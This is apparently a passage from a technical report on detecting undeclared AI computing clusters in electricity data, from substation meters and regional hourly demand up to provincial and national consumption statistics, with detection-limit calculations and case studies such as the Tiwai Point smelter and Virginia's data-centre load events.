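In all nine cases a 100 MW load is above the limit, though only slightly in the last. Many substations could not carry such a load, so the comparison has little practical relevance for them. *Acquiring Better Load Estimates by Combining Anomaly and Change Point Detection* (Bouman, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2024) covers 180 Dutch substations with average loads from hundreds of kilowatts to tens of megawatts. On most of them, a 100 MW cluster would exceed the total of all other load.

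Such a cluster also draws too much current for ordinary local lines. At 13 kilovolts, 100 MW is about 4,400 amperes, while at 138 kilovolts it is about 420. Heating in a given wire rises with the square of the current, so it would be more than a hundred times as great at the lower voltage. PJM's 13-kilovolt example is for a load of less than 5 MW. The cluster will therefore usually have its own high-voltage connection and meter. That meter reads close to zero until the site opens and then climbs to 100 MW, so an analyst can see the increase without a baseline model. The analyst does need a complete list of large connections, and then has to work out what each new one supplies.

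The statistical test is more useful for smaller sites that share a substation. Scher and Thiergart worried that a state might split 100,000 H100s among twenty sites. Each site would average roughly 5 to 8.5 MW at the meter, too little to detect in a 10 GW region. With 1% drift, that load would be well above the detection limit at a 20 MW substation, somewhat above it at 100 MW, and far below it at 500 MW.

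### When load moves between substations

The most troublesome false alarms at this level occur when utilities move load between substations. When a cable fails or needs work, the utility opens some switches and closes others so that a neighbouring substation supplies the affected streets. Load at that substation jumps and may stay high for months, which looks on its meter like the arrival of a large customer.

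Bouman and colleagues studied this problem with Alliander, a Dutch network company. Alliander needs to know the highest and lowest normal load of each substation to decide where to expand the grid, and a temporary transfer distorts both. The data are readings taken every 15 minutes, mostly for a full year, in which people had marked measurement errors and transfers by hand. Of the marked events, 985 lasted up to 6 hours and were mostly measurement errors, 408 lasted between 6 hours and 3 days, 72 lasted between 3 and 42 days, and 12 lasted longer. The durations in the data imply that those 12 averaged 73 days.

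Twelve long events among 180 substations would push the false alarm rate of a test designed for 1% well above that level. If half of them added load to the affected substation, a search of 1,000 substations would find about 33 such increases a year. Some would be too small to matter, but a 10 MW transfer lasting 73 days would add about 8 MW to a 90-day average, twice the limit for a 100 MW substation with 1% drift.

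The method that Bouman and colleagues developed has three steps:

1. Estimate what the substation should be supplying by adding up its customers. The estimate uses readings from large customers and smart meters, and typical profiles for everyone else. Rescale it to fit the substation's readings, ignoring the highest and lowest tenth so that unusual periods don't affect the fit, and subtract it.
2. Look for long events in the difference. An algorithm called binary segmentation cuts the series in two at the point that makes each part most uniform, then cuts the parts again until further cuts gain too little. Any segment whose average is too far from a reference value counts as a transfer.
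3. Look for short events in what remains, by flagging single readings too far from the median.

Segmentation finds small but lasting shifts and misses most short events, which the test on single readings is better at catching, though it misses the small shifts. Running both on the full series and accepting an alarm from either produced too many false positives. It worked better to run segmentation first and then test single readings only in the segments that passed. An isolation forest, a more complicated machine-learning method, did no better than the simple test on single readings.

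Bouman and colleagues tuned the method on 120 substations and tested it on the other 60. It got the maximum load exactly right for 75% of them and within 10% for 88%. They assessed minimum loads only at the 23 substations that sometimes sent power back to the grid, and the method got 87% of those exactly right. Without filtering, the worst estimates were 300% too high. Alliander has used versions of the method since 2021 in place of a yearly exercise that took several employees a month.

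It is much less accurate at detecting individual events. On a scale where 1 means finding every event with no false positives, segmentation scored just under 0.5 for the longest events, and the tests for short events scored about 0.2. In one case, neither the human expert nor the algorithm marked a suspicious stretch as a transfer, and closer inspection of the data did not show whether it was one. An analyst can get the peak load right while misjudging many events, because only a few affect the peak.

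The first step can also hide a cluster, because the estimate includes the readings of large customers. A cluster with an ordinary meter would be on both sides of the subtraction and cancel out. The difference is load that the customer records leave out or assign to the wrong substation. Bouman and colleagues attribute most bad estimates to incorrect maps of which customer belongs to which substation. To find a metered but undeclared cluster, an analyst should either use a baseline built from weather and calendar data or examine the large customers directly.

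Switching logs would settle many of these cases, but they can be incomplete. Cavraro, Arghandeh and von Meier (2015), in *Distribution Network Topology Detection with Time Series Measurement Data Analysis*, point out that switches don't always report their positions reliably, and that a reported position can be wrong because a switch has malfunctioned or a maintenance crew has moved it without telling anyone. They propose recognising each switching action from the pattern of voltage changes it causes, which requires precise sensors out on the network.

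A simpler remedy is to add up the loads of neighbouring substations. If 10 MW of load moves from one to another, the total stays the same apart from a small change in losses, but a new 10 MW customer raises it by 10 MW. The total is noisier than a single substation's record, so its detection limit is higher. For five substations of 100 MW each, with 1% drift, the limit for the total is 20 MW if their errors move together and 9 MW if they are independent, compared with 4 MW for each substation alone.

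An analyst can avoid much of that disadvantage by testing each substation separately and using neighbouring substations only to check alarms. In 15-minute data, a transfer appears as a rise at one substation and a simultaneous, equal fall at another. The daily pattern of the added load also helps identify a transfer, because transferred homes and shops use less at night, while a training cluster adds about as much at 3 a.m. as at 7 p.m.

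The total across neighbouring substations can also reveal load that is missing from a single substation's record. If a utility moves other customers to a neighbouring substation to make room for a cluster, the cluster's own substation shows only part of the increase. Both checks require a map of which substations can supply each other's customers, because leaving one out can make a transfer look like new load.

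### A test on public data: the Tiwai Point smelter

New Zealand's regulator, the Electricity Authority, publishes half-hourly readings for each grid exit point, where the national grid supplies a local network or a large customer. Most countries keep such records private. Each file covers one month, and most appear within two weeks of the month's end, according to the list in the Authority's *Grid export*.

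In 2024 a very large, flat load on this grid changed on known dates. The aluminium smelter at Tiwai Point normally draws 572 MW, more than any other customer in the country. Low rainfall had left the hydroelectric lakes short of water, so the power company Meridian Energy used a contract under which it could pay the smelter to use less. The Electricity Authority, in *The Tiwai Point smelter demand response in winter 2024*, gives the size of each cut:

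| Cut in full effect from | Reduction | Share of smelter's normal load | Share of average national load |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | 50 MW | 9% | 1.1% |
| August 19 | 185 MW | 32% | 4.2% |
| August 23 | 205 MW | 36% | 4.7% |

The last column is calculated assuming an average national load of 4,400 MW, which follows from the smelter's 13% share in the Electricity Authority's *NZAS demand overview*. The smelter cut its load instead of adding to it, but the detection formula is the same for cuts and increases.

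The cutback is unmistakable at the smelter's own meter. The smelter has its own grid exit point, TWI2201, and a separate set of data files, according to the Electricity Authority's (2025) reply to an information request. The regulator's chart of daily use shows a reduction of more than a third without any statistical treatment. The August cut is visible even though it was gradual. Meridian Energy's *Meridian issues new demand response exercise notice to NZAS* (2024) scheduled it between July 30 and August 18.

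The same cutback is hard to distinguish from other changes in demand in the national total. Between June 10 and September 30, the smelter used about 330 GWh less than normal. This is an average cut of 122 MW, or 21% of the smelter's normal load but less than 3% of the country's. With the example region's inputs, the detection limit for the whole country would be about 4%, or nearly 180 MW. The full 205 MW cut would exceed this limit if it lasted 90 days, but the 122 MW average would not.

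The monthly totals are as hard to interpret as that calculation suggests. According to the Electricity Authority's *Was electricity demand higher in 2024?*, national demand was below its 2018–23 average in June and from August to November, but above it in July, when the smelter was already using less. June felt milder than usual, which reduced heating. Heavy spring rain probably reduced irrigation, and wood processors also cut production or closed. The regulator could distinguish these causes because it had separate readings for the big industrial sites. Excluding those sites, demand was above average in every month except June.

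The smelter's restart resembles a new cluster more closely than its cutback does. The Electricity Authority expected the smelter to return to full output in mid-April 2025, about six and a half months after the cutback ended. If it added load at a steady pace, its average load over the first 90 days would have been about 47 MW above the September level, an increase of roughly 13% for the smelter but only about 1% of national load. An analyst could have seen the growth within weeks from the smelter's readings, but would probably have missed it during those 90 days with only the national total.

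The smelter is an easy case in one respect, because everyone knew where to look and its meter recorded nothing else. The detection limits for a mixed substation would apply to an undeclared cluster that shared an exit point with a town. The public files are also less reliable than they look. The Electricity Authority does not use them internally, publishes them as it receives them, and says it cannot fully document them. A later request to the Authority identified series missing from the April 2026 file for one exit point. Adding up the columns without checking for missing series would show a false drop in demand there, and a false new load if the series came back.

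### The limit for a search, and the access it needs

The limits calculated so far are for one substation that the analyst already suspects. Keeping the false alarm rate at 1% across a search of 1,000 substations raises each limit by 54%. With 1% drift, the limit is then about 1.2 MW at a 20 MW substation, 6 MW at a 100 MW one and 31 MW at a 500 MW one, or roughly 6% of average load. For the less predictable substations, with 5% spread and 5% drift, the limits are about 6, 29 and 143 MW. A wide search could therefore miss a 100 MW load only at a large substation with unusually erratic demand, and even there a list of large connections should reveal it. The twenty-site cluster is harder to detect, because a wide search would find its sites at small substations, might find them at medium-sized ones, and would miss them at large ones.

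All of these figures assume that transfers have been ruled out, so the analyst needs readings from the suspected substation and its neighbours, and preferably switching logs. A baseline of several years also requires old readings, which often exist because AESO makes owners keep metering data for at least eight years. AESO also requires new substations that supply local networks to have the equipment for metering individual feeders, the lines that leave the substation. Feeder readings would lower the limits further and make transfers easier to trace.

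If a country does not publish this data, an analyst would need its agreement or a serious intelligence operation to get all of it. A few stolen readings would not be enough, because a search can miss extra load at any substation or large connection that is not on its list.

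## Finding a new load in regional hourly demand

Anyone can download hourly demand data for the United States and much of Europe, so an analyst without substation readings can still run the test. But a balancing area may serve tens of millions of people, and a cluster has to stand out against their combined demand.

### What the demand figure includes

The American data come from EIA's Hourly Electric Grid Monitor, often called EIA-930 after the form that operators fill in. An area's demand is in effect the output of its power plants minus its net exports, so it includes losses in the high-voltage network as well as customers' use. It also includes the load of an undeclared cluster, as long as the plants that supply the cluster are included in the output.

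Operators count only generators they manage or can see, according to Catalyst Cooperative's *core_eia930__hourly_operations*, the documentation for a cleaned version of the data. This excludes much of the generation on local networks, including rooftop solar panels, so reported demand omits the electricity these sources supply. EIA (2022) also tells operators to exclude electricity that they know is charging storage. EIA warns that its hourly figures do not add up to its monthly and annual ones because the hourly monitor covers fewer generators. An analyst should therefore never fit a baseline to one series and test it on the other.

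The hourly series also has gaps and impossible values. Catalyst Cooperative's *out_eia930__hourly_operations* replaces these with estimates and includes a code for the reason behind each one. An estimate can't be used to tell whether a new load was running, so the analyst should leave estimated hours out of the test. Demand by subregion is more useful for a search because the areas are smaller, but according to Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, it is available only from July 2018 and only for some operators.

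New England shows how much the choice of series matters. Its grid operator, ISO-NE, publishes one measure of load from the control room's live readings and another from billing meters, which also captures small generators that the control room doesn't monitor. *System & Market Operations Report* (George, 2026) gives June 2026 averages of 13,034 MW for the first and 13,783 MW for the second. Splicing the two together would create a false load of about 750 MW. Even without splicing, the change since June 2025 depends on the measure. The first fell by 1.2% and the second by 0.5%, a difference of about 90 MW, or nearly one small cluster.

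European grid operators publish similar data through their association, ENTSO-E. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) uses ENTSO-E's hourly series for Germany from 2016 to 2019. That series includes Luxembourg, so an analyst comparing it with German national statistics would have to account for the difference.

### How well ordinary demand can be predicted

Operators publish the errors of their day-ahead forecasts, which give a first idea of the noise. *System Operations Report* lists PJM's average error across all hours as 1.02% for October 2025 (Smith and Kimmel, 2025), 1.78% for December 2025 (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) and 1.60% for July 2026 (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026). On a load of 100 GW, an error of 1.60% is 1.6 GW, more than most of the largest clusters draw.

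Much of this error comes from the weather forecast. In July 2026, PJM's forecast of the daily peak was off by more than 3% on seven days, and Smoker and Kimmel attribute all seven errors to the weather. It was hotter than expected on some days, cooler or rainier on others, and smoky on two. An analyst looking back knows the actual weather and can remove most of these errors.

ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, makes that correction itself. It reruns its current forecasting model with the weather that actually occurred, which its *Load Forecast* calls a backcast, so the remaining error comes from the model. That error is close to the residual a detector needs, but an analyst would have to keep an old version of the model because the current one may already account for the new load.

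ERCOT's published forecast errors are harder to use. The 4,000 MW target in ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) is for net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, so it also includes errors in forecasting that output. For demand alone, ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rates a potential shortfall in the two-day-ahead forecast as low if it is below 1,500 MW and high if it is above 3,000 MW. Enverus, which sells a rival forecast, puts ERCOT's day-ahead error at 3.06% for the end of one October, when a cold front arrived. Enverus chose a difficult few days, so the figure is a poor guide to a normal month.

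Smaller areas are not much noisier in percentage terms. *Efficient and Robust Equilibrium Strategies of Utilities in Day-ahead Market* (2019) used a neural network to forecast demand for a utility in Maine, and the errors had a standard deviation of 38.7 MWh. Maine's load reached 1,832 MW at the January 2026 peak, according to ISO-NE's *System & Market Operations Report* (2026). If the utility serves roughly the whole state, that standard deviation is about 2% of peak load and a somewhat larger share of average load. In Germany, *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* found errors averaging 1.56% of mean load, and each hour's error was close to the previous hour's.

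Forecast errors at different places also tend to coincide. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) traced one utility's forecast errors to individual points on its network. In the hours when the forecast of total load was badly wrong, the forecasts for most points were wrong in the same direction. Such shared errors also cause Sevlian and Rajagopal's minimum error for large groups of customers.

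An average absolute error of 1.6% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2% if the errors are normally distributed, so the example region's daily spread of 2% is a reasonable approximation. Averaging over a day cancels some of the hourly error, but freezing the baseline adds error that a day-ahead forecaster can correct.

### What the French energy crisis reveals about drift

Forecast errors reveal almost nothing about gradual changes in demand, because forecasters keep updating their models. The baseline for French demand that Doumèche and colleagues left unchanged for five years is more informative. They used the residuals from 2018 and 2019 to set a band of two standard deviations around normal demand. Apart from the lockdowns and the winter of 2022–23, the 15-day average of the residuals stayed within that band. A 1 GW cluster would have added about 2% to French demand, which might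 well have been too little to push the average outside the band.

Two estimates of that winter's drop also show roughly how far competent baselines can disagree. The grid operator's estimate was smaller than that of Doumèche and colleagues by 1.6% of demand, or about 800 MW, though they covered slightly different periods. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a drift of 1% isn't pessimistic.

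The static model's average error of 3.5% in the energy-saving period overstates the noise in a normal winter, because part of that error comes from the energy savings.

### Detection limits by size of area

The table uses a daily spread of 2%, a day-to-day correlation of 0.7 and, where stated, drift of 1%. The limits are calculated, not published, and rounded to two significant figures. The usual shortcut underestimates the number of effective days in a week, so the one-week columns add up the correlations individually, which makes seven days equivalent to 1.9 independent ones.

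| Average load | 1 week, no drift | 1 week, 1% drift | 3 months, no drift | 3 months, 1% drift | 1 year, no drift | 1 year, 1% drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 52 MW | 63 MW | 18 MW | 40 MW | 9 MW | 37 MW |
| 10 GW | 520 MW | 630 MW | 180 MW | 400 MW | 90 MW | 370 MW |
| 25 GW | 1,300 MW | 1,600 MW | 450 MW | 1,000 MW | 220 MW | 930 MW |
| 100 GW | 5,200 MW | 6,300 MW | 1,800 MW | 4,000 MW | 900 MW | 3,700 MW |

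A 100 MW cluster is detectable within a week in an area the size of Maine. Detecting it in a 10 GW area would take a year without drift, and every real area has some drift. A 1 GW cluster is easy to find in a 10 GW area, borderline at 25 GW and well below the detection limit in an area the size of PJM. These limits apply when a single area is already suspected. Searching all 65 American balancing areas would raise them by about 35%.

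The West zone of ERCOT is a real area of about 10 GW. Its load averaged about 8.8 GW in 2024 and 9.9 GW in 2025, based on monthly figures in Potomac Economics' *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2026). The increase of roughly 1,090 MW is almost three times the one-year limit with drift, so the test would raise an alarm.

Most of the new load in the West Texas zone looks flat. A flat load raises the average and the peak by the same amount, and the zone's monthly peaks rose by about 1,350 MW on average, not far above the 1,090 MW rise in its average load. The zone's load was already unusually flat, averaging 91% of its peak in December 2025, compared with 68% in ERCOT's North zone. But West Texas has oil fields that pump day and night, cryptocurrency mines, and declared data centers. The zone total cannot show whether the extra gigawatt came from one cluster or from hundreds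 of ordinary customers.

### What operators see when load changes suddenly

On the evening of July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid within 90 seconds. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, attributes the loss to a small equipment failure. PJM places the loss in its Dominion zone, which covers much of Virginia.

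A lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches disconnected the line and repeatedly tried to reconnect it, but each attempt hit the same fault. Over 82 seconds the voltage in the area dipped six times, never for longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centers have controls that count such dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the site switches to its own backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

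The power plants were suddenly producing more than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Local voltage climbed to 7% above normal, and operators disconnected equipment that was keeping it high. NERC then had to ask the data centers' owners why the load had dropped. The drop that operators saw was the sum of losses of 2 to 85 MW at about 60 separate loads, spread across 25 to 30 substations, according to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025).

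A larger repeat gives a sense of scale. On July 22, 2026, another line fault in the zone caused a transfer to backup power of about 3,800 MW, the largest that PJM has experienced. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports a peak frequency of 60.092 Hz. By simple proportion from the two events, a sudden change of 100 MW would move the frequency by only 0.002 to 0.003 Hz, and 1 GW by about 0.03 Hz. The frequency is also nearly the same across the whole eastern grid, so it does not locate the load. (High-speed grid sensors, which record voltage and frequency many times a second, are a separate source of evidence.)

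Much of a brief drop in load disappears in hourly data. In the 2026 event, the zone's load fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW in one minute, but the customers came back within half an hour. Even if all of them had stayed off the grid for the full 30 minutes, the zone's demand from 8 to 9 a.m. would have been about 1,700 MWh lower. An analyst should notice that reduction in the zone's data, where it would be roughly 10% of the hour's total, but it would be less than 2% of PJM's total, about the size of an ordinary forecast error.

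### Steps, ramps and swings

A new cluster that switched on all at once would make frequency and voltage fall. Few will do so, because NERC advises operators to set limits in their customer agreements on how quickly a large load may connect, and construction in stages spreads the growth out much further.

A cluster that grows steadily to 1 GW over a year adds 2.7 MW a day, or about 0.1 MW an hour. That hourly increase is too small to notice among the adjustments operators make to power plants all day to follow demand. By the time the total is large, the operator's forecasting model already accounts for the growth. Neither grid frequency nor forecast error ever gives a reason to investigate. The load is still in the demand record, but an analyst can find it only by comparing demand with a baseline from before the growth started.

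Some clusters' power use will also vary once they are running. Hourly averages remove the second-by-second swings of training but keep slower changes, such as the drop when a cluster sits idle between training runs. Demand from a cluster that serves users follows their daily routine, as demand from homes and offices does, so its hourly pattern is harder to recognise.

The next table compares arrivals in a 10 GW area watched for one year, with the same assumptions as before. Each limit is the cluster's load at full power.

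| How the load behaves | Limit without drift | Limit with 1% drift |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on the first day and stays constant | 90 MW | 370 MW |
| Grows steadily and reaches full power on the last day | 180 MW | 740 MW |
| Runs and stops in alternate weeks, schedule unknown | 180 MW | 740 MW |
| Runs and stops in alternate weeks, schedule known | 140 MW | 140 MW |

The last row is lower than one might expect because an analyst who knows the schedule can compare running weeks with idle ones. Slow drift affects both almost equally, so it cancels. The same comparison would work for irregular stoppages if the analyst got the dates from an informant or a satellite image of the cooling equipment. Without dates, the analyst would have to try many possible schedules and raise the alarm threshold accordingly.

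### One site in Virginia's growth

Load has grown gradually in the Dominion zone, which serves the largest concentration of data centers in the world, but the increase is large enough to see without a statistical test. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) gives a winter peak of 25,413 MW in 2025–26, up 45% since 2019–20, and a summer peak of 23,905 MW in 2025, up 23% since 2019. Of the 50 hours of highest demand between 2019 and 2025, 47 fell in the last two years.

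The percentages correspond to increases of about 7.9 GW in winter and 4.5 GW in summer. A flat load such as a data center's should add about the same amount in both seasons, so data centers alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Cold weather and electric heating probably account for some of it. EIA also lists electric vehicles and building electrification among the causes of Virginia's growth.

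The winter peak rose by an average of about 1,300 MW a year over six years. A 100 MW site equals four weeks of that growth, and a 1 GW site about nine months. The size of the peak is itself uncertain by more than 100 MW. The utility's own list, which Wharton reproduces, gives the highest load of the same winter as 25,168 MW, which is 245 MW below EIA's figure.

The general limits are too optimistic here because the zone is changing so quickly. Using 17.4 GW, the zone's load on the July 2026 morning just before the fault, as a rough average, 1% drift would put the limit at about 700 MW after three months. The test would then find a 1 GW site but miss a 100 MW one. But a baseline frozen before a year of growth would be wrong by far more than 1%, so the analyst would have to extrapolate the growth. If growth is 1,300 MW a year and the estimate is off by a quarter, the error is about 330 MW.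 That error alone would raise the limit to roughly 1,200 MW, and the test would miss the 1 GW site too.

An error of that size is plausible. PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) compares the data center load that PJM expected at the July 2025 peak with what the utilities measured. For the Dominion zone, the two figures differed by 593 MW, on a data center load of roughly 5 GW. That difference equals almost six 100 MW sites, even though PJM had the utilities' submissions about their customers. A surplus of 600 MW over expectations in this zone would therefore be weak evidence of a hidden cluster.

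Metered data for the known sites would help more than a better estimate of the trend. If an analyst subtracts about 5.5 GW of declared data center load, about 12 GW remains from homes, offices and other customers. If that remainder drifts by 1%, the detection limit after three months is about 480 MW, which is low enough to reveal a hidden 1 GW site but still too high to reveal a 100 MW one.

An outsider can seldom do this subtraction. The utilities keep the hourly readings, and PJM publishes monthly and annual peaks. Several of its zones have no historical figures. For the Baltimore zone, PJM withholds the measured load because it comes from a single large customer. The confidentiality rule therefore hides the figure when it would describe one site, although withholding it confirms that the site exists.

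### Does night-time demand work better?

Annual peaks are a poor way to detect flat load because they depend heavily on the weather on one or two days. In ERCOT, average load rose by about 3.2 GW between 2024 and 2025 while the annual peak fell by 1.4 GW, according to figures from Potomac Economics.

A training cluster should be easier to detect in demand from the small hours, because it keeps running while most people are asleep. Total demand is also lower then, so a given cluster makes up a larger share of it. In May 2026, ERCOT's load ranged from 40,589 MW to 77,822 MW, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview* (2026). A 1 GW load would be 2.5% of the minimum and 1.3% of the peak.

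If demand in the 10 GW example region averages 7.5 GW between 2 and 5 a.m., and spread and drift stay the same in percentage terms, the three-month limit falls from 400 MW to about 300 MW. If night-time drift is only half as large, the limit falls to about 190 MW. Night readings therefore make a medium-sized cluster noticeably easier to detect, but a 100 MW cluster is still too small.

Whether demand is easier to predict at night depends on the season. PJM's forecasts were less accurate at the peak hour than on average in October 2025 and July 2026. In December they were more accurate at the peak, with an error of 1.57% compared with 1.78% across all hours, according to Smith and Kimmel. In areas with much electric heating, demand may be no easier to predict on winter nights than on winter days.

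The clearest advantage of using overnight demand is that there is no solar power at night. George estimates that solar panels on customers' premises in New England produced an average of 1,867 MW in June 2026, 19% more than a year earlier. This growth reduced average grid demand by roughly 200 to 300 MW, depending on the measure of load. That reduction could have hidden a 200 MW cluster that opened during the year if one looked only at the 24-hour average. The cluster would still add to demand at 3 a.m., when the panels produce nothing.

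For the same reason, analysts should average demand in fixed night-time hours over many days instead of using the published monthly minimum. New England's minimum for June 2026 was 7,721 MW, in the hour before noon on June 2, when solar panels were supplying much of the region. A change in that minimum would largely reflect sunshine and new panels. But night-time demand will rise slowly as more people buy electric cars, which they often charge overnight, even where nobody has built a data center.

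## Finding a new load in provincial and national statistics

Where hourly demand is not public, an analyst can use monthly and annual consumption figures. Statistical agencies break these down by type of customer, which operators don't do for hourly figures. A cluster is a much larger share of the electricity sold to businesses, or to data centers alone, than of the total.

However, the areas are usually large, the figures arrive late, and an annual total obscures changes within the year. A 1 GW cluster that opens on October 1 adds only 2.2 TWh to that year's total, the same as a 250 MW cluster running since January. The agencies' methods also introduce errors, some of them larger than the cluster's consumption.

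### How the United States compiles its figures

EIA collects electricity sales data on two forms. The annual form, EIA-861, is a census of about 3,300 companies. The monthly form, EIA-861M, goes to a sample of about 500 of the largest utilities and to all the competing suppliers in states where customers can choose one, according to EIA's *Technical notes*, which still use the form's former name. Companies have until the end of the following month to reply, according to the form's instructions. EIA published the June 2026 figures on August 26 in *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) and the annual data for 2025 on October 7, 2026.

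For a utility outside the monthly sample, EIA estimates sales from the utility's last annual report and the current sales of the sampled utilities. If a new cluster buys its power from such a utility, the monthly figures will omit it until the next annual census. EIA then multiplies every month's figure for each state and sector by the ratio of the annual total to the sum of the monthly figures. This corrects the total for the year but spreads the load of a cluster that opened in October over all twelve months.

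The smallest companies fill in a short form, EIA-861S. They have to complete the full form only once every eight years (Federal Register, 2025). On the short form, they report total sales without dividing them among homes, businesses and factories, according to EIA. The annual total would include one of these companies' sales to a cluster, but EIA would have to estimate the cluster's sector.

Some utilities class a customer as commercial or industrial by its line of business and others by how much power it uses, so a data center that is commercial under the first rule may be industrial under the second. If a utility changes its rule, sales can move between sectors without any change in consumption. *Which States Are Seeing the Fastest Growth in Commercial and Industrial Electricity*, an analysis of EIA data by the software company Journyx, shows a possible case in Texas. In the first four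 months of 2026, commercial sales there were 3.75 TWh higher than a year earlier, and industrial sales were 3.80 TWh lower. Both changes could be real and nearly equal by coincidence, but reclassified customers would produce the same pattern. An analyst who looked only at commercial sales would infer a new load averaging 1.3 GW.

Monthly sales figures also don't match calendar months, because they come from bills that cover 28 to 35 days. Some of June's consumption is counted in July. This has little effect on annual totals, but it makes the start date of a new load uncertain by several weeks.

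EIA's checks may help an analyst indirectly, because a utility would have to explain a sudden jump in sales. EIA's software flags any value outside the range expected from the utility's history, and staff phone the utility to ask about it. But if they can't resolve the question, EIA treats the value as an error and replaces it with an estimate, which would remove a real cluster's load from that month's figures.

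### How China compiles its figures

China's energy regulator, the National Energy Administration, reports consumption about three weeks after each month ends. Its *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) divides the October 2026 total of 870.9 TWh among agriculture, industry and construction, services, and households, and gives separate figures for a few fast-growing activities, including internet data services. The annual total comes out just as quickly. China Information News' *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026) reported in January that the country had used 10,368.2 TWh in 2025, 5.0% more than in 2024.

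Chinese and American electricity totals measure different things. The Shanghai economy and informatization commission's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026) gives the city's 2025 consumption as 208.9 TWh, which is exactly the sum of the 109.1 TWh generated in Shanghai and the 99.8 TWh brought in from outside. A total calculated this way must include the energy lost in the city's wires. American sales figures include only what utilities bill to customers, so they would miss a cluster that no utility billed, while Shanghai's total would still include it.

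Consumption and production figures can also differ in coverage. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production in October 2025* (2025) covers industrial companies above a certain size, so it omits smaller producers. If an analyst subtracted the bureau's monthly generation from the regulator's consumption, part of the difference would come from that omission.

Adding up provincial figures carries a similar risk. Shanghai counts imported electricity where it arrives, so losses on the long lines that deliver it must appear in another province's figures or only in the national total. The provincial figures may therefore not add up to the national total, even if every office reports honestly. A mismatch of 0.1% would be about 10 TWh, more than a 1 GW cluster uses in a year. Following one province over time, using figures from the same office, is safer than looking for a cluster in the difference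 between the provincial sum and the national total.

### How large the errors are in megawatts

The table expresses several revisions and gaps as the constant load that would have the same effect, calculated from the published figures.

| Error | Energy | Equivalent constant load |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of a monthly Chinese figure to the nearest 0.1 TWh | up to 0.05 TWh | up to 67 MW |
| Later revision of US household sales for 2025 | 4.2 TWh | 470 MW |
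| Typical revision of US monthly generation in 2004–06, applied to 2025 sales | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–2.0 GW |
| Difference between two implied values for China's use in October 2024 | 2.8 TWh | 3.8 GW |
| Revision of growth in US commercial sales, 2019–2023 | 33 TWh | 3.8 GW |

The household revision is the difference between the 1,515.0 TWh given for 2025 in the August 2026 tables and the 1,519.2 TWh in a later EIA table. *Comparison of Preliminary Monthly Data Versus Final Monthly Data* gives the percentages for 2004–06. They are old and describe generation instead of sales, but the newer revisions are similar in size.

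The revision to commercial sales is much more serious. In June 2024, EIA's *Commercial electricity demand grew fastest in states with rapid computing facility growth* (2024) put commercial sales in 2023 at 14 TWh, or 1%, above those of 2019. The final data show an increase of 47 TWh. The 33 TWh difference is almost as much as four large clusters use in a year, so anyone who cited the first figure as evidence that computing was adding little to national demand would have been wrong.

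Final figures can change too. EIA's policy is to consider revising them if the national figure would change by at least 1%, and to leave smaller corrections to the discretion of the office's director. One percent of US sales is equivalent to a constant load of 4.6 GW. EIA sometimes makes smaller corrections, as in March 2020, when it revised 2018 industrial sales in several states, mainly Florida, according to its *Electric Sales, Revenue, and Average Price*. An analyst who doesn't save each edition of the data may mistake a correction for a new load.

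China's revisions are harder to trace because the regulator publishes growth rates without always restating the earlier figure. The October 2025 figure shows no sign of revision. Mysteel's *China's Oct electricity use rises at fastest pace this year* (2025) reported 857.2 TWh at the time, and dividing the October 2026 figure by 1.016, to remove its 1.6% growth, gives the same amount.

Two reported growth rates imply different totals for October 2024. Mysteel reported growth of 10.4% for the following year, which implies 776.4 TWh. The regulator now says that consumption has grown by an average of 6.1% a year since October 2024, which implies 773.6 TWh. Rounding explains only part of the gap. Perhaps the regulator used a revised figure for one calculation and the original for the other.

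### How large a cluster is beside a province or a country

The usual detection formula also works for annual totals if the standard deviation around the trend replaces the standard error. A straight line fitted to US electricity sales from 2016 to 2025 rises by about 30 TWh a year. Annual sales vary around that line with a standard deviation of 68 TWh, or 1.7% of 2025 sales. They were furthest from the line in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when they fell 119 TWh below it.

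A standard deviation of 1.7% gives a detection limit of 6.1% of annual consumption. The next table applies this limit to every place listed, although it was calculated only for the United States. The figure for Sichuan is approximate and comes from a comparison in Caixin's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025). The three unnamed provinces illustrate size. The limits apply to a cluster that runs all year in one place the analyst already suspects.

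| Place | Annual consumption | Share taken by 100 MW | Share taken by 1 GW | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 10,368 TWh | 0.008% | 0.08% | 73 GW |
| United States, 2025 | 4,058 TWh | 0.02% | 0.2% | 28 GW |
| Sichuan | about 400 TWh | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.8 GW |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 209 TWh | 0.4% | 4.2% | 1.5 GW |
| Virginia, 2024 | 138 TWh | 0.6% | 6.3% | 970 MW |
| Province using 100 TWh | 100 TWh | 0.9% | 8.8% | 700 MW |
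| Province using 50 TWh | 50 TWh | 1.8% | 18% | 350 MW |
| North Dakota, 2024 | 29.8 TWh | 2.9% | 29% | 210 MW |
| Province using 20 TWh | 20 TWh | 4.4% | 44% | 140 MW |

The totals for the two states are retail sales from EIA's *Virginia Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) and EIA's *North Dakota Electricity Profile 2024* (2025).

On these assumptions, a 1 GW cluster is detectable only where annual consumption is below about 143 TWh, and a 100 MW cluster only where it is below about 14 TWh. Neither is detectable in China's national total, where the detection limit is 73 GW, more than the average load of Shanghai and Sichuan combined.

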